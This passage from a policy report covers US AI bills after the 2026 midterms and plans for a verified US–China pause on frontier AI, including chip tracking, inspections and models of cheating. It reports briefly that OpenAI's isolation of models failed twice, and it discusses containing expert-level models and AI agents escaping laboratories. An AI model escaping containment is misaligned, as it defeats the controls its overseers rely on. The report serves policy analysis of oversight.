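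The race argument is strong against a long pause by the United States alone. A pause of a year or more could use up the lead of four to seven months in hacking ability over open-weight models, many of them Chinese. American officials would then face models at least as capable as their own that they could neither inspect nor withdraw. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. His bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the domestic pause would not wait for either. The sponsors argue that a country gains nothing by building superintelligence first if nobody can control it. This does not apply to the less advanced systems that the bill would also pause, which a rival could control and use.

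The same objection is much weaker against the other three bills, because a review before release delays sales but not training. But the SAFE draft's limits on growth could cost far more, depending on how strictly CAISI sets them.

Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), objects that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and points out that his bill leaves many AI systems alone. Both could be right, because researchers could keep using existing models during a pause but would have to do without better ones. How much would be lost depends on the length of the pause, which the sponsors have not fixed.

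Some people who worry about superintelligence also did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### After the midterms

In mid-September, senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move, according to Stanciuc. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. By December he had not signed on to Trahan's revision. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

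The next Congress will be friendlier to these bills. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a Trump veto.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 218 | 51, after 60 vote to end debate |
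| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed for an override | Up to 31 | 11 |

Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican senators to send Trump a bill. They would need about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators to override his veto. These figures assume that every member votes and that no Democrat defects.

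The SAFE draft has one formal Republican backer, and the other two regulatory bills have none. A wider group may be forming. In November, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Moran, one of its leaders, has since urged Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

Voters seem worried about AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, as Lau and colleagues reported. But the question combined two subjects, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence. More direct evidence comes from a poll published by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. They may not, however, support a cabinet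 department or 20-year prison terms as the way to get one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seems very unlikely to become law while Trump is president. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won, but the party's new leaders have not settled who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the panel to protect their own powers. The new majority also has other urgent business, including inquiries into Nvidia and the export of AI chips to China.

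Requirements for outside audits and safety incident reports have the best chance of passing, though that part of the FRONTIER Act would do the least to stop a model. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. A licensing law would be harder to get past Trump, who ruled out mandatory licensing in his June order. But his officials have since approved releases without such a law, and companies tired of unwritten rules might prefer a statute with deadlines and a right of appeal.

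Trahan's revision also changed what the bill offers the industry. The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models, so companies would have accepted federal rules in return for escaping many state ones. The revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and the other two bills also leave stronger state laws in place. Companies therefore have less reason to support any of the three, and states have more freedom to act first. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments.

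## An international pause and how it could be checked

President Trump's race argument is much weaker against a pause that China joins. But each government would need to know whether the other had stopped. Two groups of researchers have published detailed plans for a deal between the United States and China, and papers from 2026 examine whether anyone could enforce such a deal.

### Plan A: slow down, stop in 2035, restart in 2040

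In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*. It sets out Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

By the late 2020s, a series of alarms like the one over Claude Mythos Preview convinces American officials that they have lost control of AI, but they fear that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. They propose joint regulation, and the two countries reach an agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, gives two reasons why China might accept: China's leaders have similar fears about AI, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

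Plan A mostly slows frontier development, and pauses it only later. From the early 2030s, both countries let companies train stronger models up to a shared ceiling that the two governments raise together. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). In 2035, when models match top human experts, frontier development stops for five years.

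During those five years, the expert-level models would help work out how to make stronger ones safe. Development would restart in 2040 if people were by then very confident in the results. The planners do not want to wait much longer, partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

Plan A depends on keeping very capable models inside data centres that they cannot escape. OpenAI's isolation of weaker models failed twice in the summer of 2026. Plan A's data centres would have better protection, with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would also monitor everything the models did. Nobody has yet tested such protections against models as good as the best human experts.

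### A draft treaty that stops earlier

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want development to stop before anyone builds such models. Their draft treaty of November 2025 sets no specific trigger for the halt. They would start it as soon as world leaders were willing, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. They acknowledge that leaders are not willing yet, so they also propose smaller first steps, beginning with transparency between governments.

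The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Further training of existing models would be banned above 10²³ operations. Companies could keep selling their current models but could not improve them much. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

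The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which would approve surprise inspections and act only by consensus. Countries could respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those failed, take steps to disrupt the project.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it only when safety researchers have had years of successes and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

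The two plans disagree most about who should do the safety research. Plan A gives much of it to AI. Scher and colleagues call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble", because early models may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. Plan A holds that people can get useful work out of a model they do not trust, as long as it cannot escape. If that is wrong, following Plan A would create the danger that Scher and colleagues want to avoid, but if it is right, the draft treaty would give up the best available help with the safety problem while the world waits for a solution.

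The draft treaty's limits may also no longer be enough by the time it is signed. They apply mainly to training, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments would also have to control how models are used once a model can do much of the work of AI research. Claude already wrote most of Anthropic's code in 2026, so a treaty signed in 2029 would probably need controls on use from the start.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

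Both plans begin with the specialised chips that train AI. New chips are easier to track, since only a few companies design them and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, can make them. Under Plan A, factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to how governments have long regulated ordinary foods.

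Inspectors would then have to find the chips already sold. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Officials could trace the remaining chips through sales records, unusual power use, intelligence work and tips from employees. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of existing chips.

The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. A hypothetical country with 7 million chips could hide 105,000, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The planners calculate that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips. But in *Additional research for Plan A* they admit to "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects, and team members' intuitions differed.

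Next, both countries would move their chips into registered data centres, which Plan A calls whitesites. Each country could send auditors to the other's sites to check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Astral Codex Ten expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. Until it is ready, Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors at the sites with physical access to the chips.

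The auditors would mainly have to tell training from ordinary use, because a data centre that runs existing models for customers could also train a new one. The draft treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a monitored site. Larger permitted training runs could use only methods on an approved list.

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% efficiency a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. Limits on chips therefore become less effective unless the treaty also slows research.

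### Research on a handful of chips

Research is much harder to inspect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

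He lists 28 measures that could help. Many involve monitoring people instead of chips, because only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview those researchers and reward whistleblowers. An American programme pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Full-time auditors could work inside AI companies, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978.

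An AI system could do some of the checking by reading a company's code and reporting to inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also examine the code for every large training run to see whether it uses an unfamiliar method. Anyone who had discovered a method in secret would then risk exposure by using it on a monitored cluster. This inspection may be the most useful of the 28 measures because it does not require finding the small cluster where the research took place.

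Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. It also depends on governments enforcing the law against their own programmes, which they would be most tempted to protect.

He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and it will get worse as AI improves. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might talk. Once models can do the research, the project will mainly need chips, so whistleblowers would be less useful. Methods for checking what a chip is doing need much more development, and a clever user might trick the AI systems that review code. Governments could also use the same powers to spy on critics or suppress legitimate research.

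The paper deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban. The scope of the ban would largely determine how well the measures worked. An inspector could fairly easily enforce a ban on all new training, but would find it much harder to separate research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Computing power keeps growing during a pause unless the agreement also limits the supply of chips. Suppose a secret training run would take 12 months with the computing power a country has when the pause begins, and this power then grows 2.5-fold a year. After two years the same run would take 12/2.5², or about 1.9 months. After five years it would take 12/2.5⁵ months, or less than four days. Inspectors who visited every three months would catch the run in the first year but could miss it by the third.

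*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets most of its progress by copying the leader and would have less to copy as the gap closed. In a joint pause, both stop, but either could restart in secret.

Gan assumes that computing doubles every six months, faster than in the simple calculation, but that quadrupling computing only doubles the speed of research. The time the follower would need to catch up in secret therefore falls more slowly.

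| When the secret work starts | Simple calculation | Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 12 months |
| After one year | 4.8 months | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 1.9 months | 5.7 months |

Whether a country benefits from cheating depends on how much it gains from each outcome. In Gan's main example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if the rival finds out and the race resumes. If *p* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is less than the 2.5 from pausing when *p* is above about 32%.

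As the pause goes on, inspectors have less time to reach that 32%, so they have to search harder, which costs more. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, they can afford enough monitoring only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, it would take less than that.

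| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | It never starts |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

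All of these cases assume a planned three-year pause, whereas Plan A's lasts five years. When monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until the restart is too close for a cheat to catch up.

The model's standard for success is low. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To reduce that to one in ten, inspectors would have to search more than three times as hard as the countries are willing to pay for, even on the first day. A government that feared a single successful breach could end everything would not accept that risk.

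Gan chose the values for each country's gains to illustrate the argument, and no evidence supports them. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. Yet in its main scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader but still finish second, because the leader would restart on schedule and regain the lead.

The benefit of pausing is just as uncertain. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 7% with a two-year joint pause, assuming that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chances rise to 99% for a race and 79% for a pause. These figures build on the AI Futures Project's own judgements about risk.

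Both calculations also assume that the cheat can use a share of a growing stock of chips. If Plan A's inspections worked, every new chip would go to a registered site and the hidden stock would not grow. Gan's dates therefore fit a loosely inspected pause better than Plan A. But better methods could help a cheat even with a fixed number of chips. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a run that would take 12 months at the start would take about 1.3 months two years later.

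Gan mainly proposes cheaper monitoring, a faster response and verified safety research, the last of which makes the pause more valuable to both countries. The agreement could also require quicker detection each year or set an earlier restart. Producing fewer chips would address the cause most directly, because how fast computing grows is one of the two inputs that most affect Gan's date. It would also be expensive, because the same chips run the AI services that both plans would let people keep using.

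### What a pause is for and when it should end

Governments might agree to a pause for different reasons. Finke lists runaway AI, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the risks they might want to reduce. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks might want to resume AI development once it had repaired its networks, while one that feared losing control of AI would see no reason to resume yet. Finke therefore argues that countries have to agree on the purpose of a limit as well as the limit itself.

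A condition for ending the pause should track the danger, be easy to verify and leave governments some control. These aims conflict. For example, countries could end the pause after a period without AI accidents, but accidents with today's models are weak evidence of how dangerous stronger models would be. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also stage an accident.

Passing a safety test may be no better. Finke describes a system that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers, none of whom got it to give harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If governments had used a test like that to decide when to end a pause, they would have ended it too early.

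Finke proposes starting with a five-year pause and creating an organisation to work out the conditions for ending it. Those conditions would have to cover runaway AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If countries could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. This gives researchers time to learn what to ask for, but a country that wanted to restart could refuse both the conditions and the extension. In Gan's main example, the agreement would also stop being worthwhile more than three years before the deadline.

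A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the quickest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. The remaining countries would have time to react if a country outside the agreement started building one. Four months may be too short if a member prepares in secret before leaving, since it could already have chips and staff in place.

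### The US-China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China are far from a pause or a way to check one. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two sides planned their next exchange for no later than November.

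A dialogue or an incident channel doesn't limit what a country may train, but either could help governments prepare for a limit. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends using the talks to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities and ways to verify compliance. This would be useful even if neither government wanted a pause yet, because equipment for monitoring data centres would take a year or more to develop. Scher and colleagues propose similar first steps.

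The American government is unlikely to propose a pause while Trump opposes slowing down. China has more to gain from a pause while it is behind. But a pause that preserved the gap would keep China behind, so its leaders might prefer Plan A, in which both countries work under the same ceiling.

### Whether fear of hacking helps

Fear of cyberattack is the most likely reason for the American and Chinese governments to start negotiating, and Plan A relies on it. Both countries have banks and power grids that an AI agent could damage if it escaped from a laboratory. But each also wants to be able to break into the other's networks. The June order against Anthropic cited the danger of its models reaching Chinese military intelligence, so American officials would be negotiating with China over an ability they do not want it to have.

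Gan's model illustrates both effects. If fear of attacks made an open race worth 0.8 to each country instead of 1.0, the agreement would hold as long as catching up took at least 5.5 months, so it would last more than two years. If a successful secret advance were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, because the country could use its new hacking ability at once, catching up would have to take at least 12.5 months for the agreement to hold. It takes only 12 months on the first day, so the agreement could not start.

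Hacking ability makes cheating on a pause more tempting than most other AI abilities would, because a state can turn even a short lead into a lasting advantage. A few months with a better model might be enough to break into a rival's networks and leave hidden access for later. A few months' lead in medical research would give a country no comparable way to make its advantage last.

A training pause would require less of states than disarmament, since the draft treaty would let them keep using existing models. States may accept a pause more easily for that reason, but the attacks that frightened them would still be possible. The two governments could more easily cooperate against attacks by escaped agents and criminals, because neither government gains from them. The new incident channel might help them cooperate without requiring either side to reveal how well it can hack.

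Inspections also conflict with security, because auditors who learn enough about a data centre to check its chips may also learn how to attack it. Gan's estimate of monitoring costs does not include this risk. States would also use hacking to enforce the pause. Scher and colleagues list cyber capabilities among the ways countries could check on one another, so a government could defend its hacking programme as a means of verifying that its rival had stopped.
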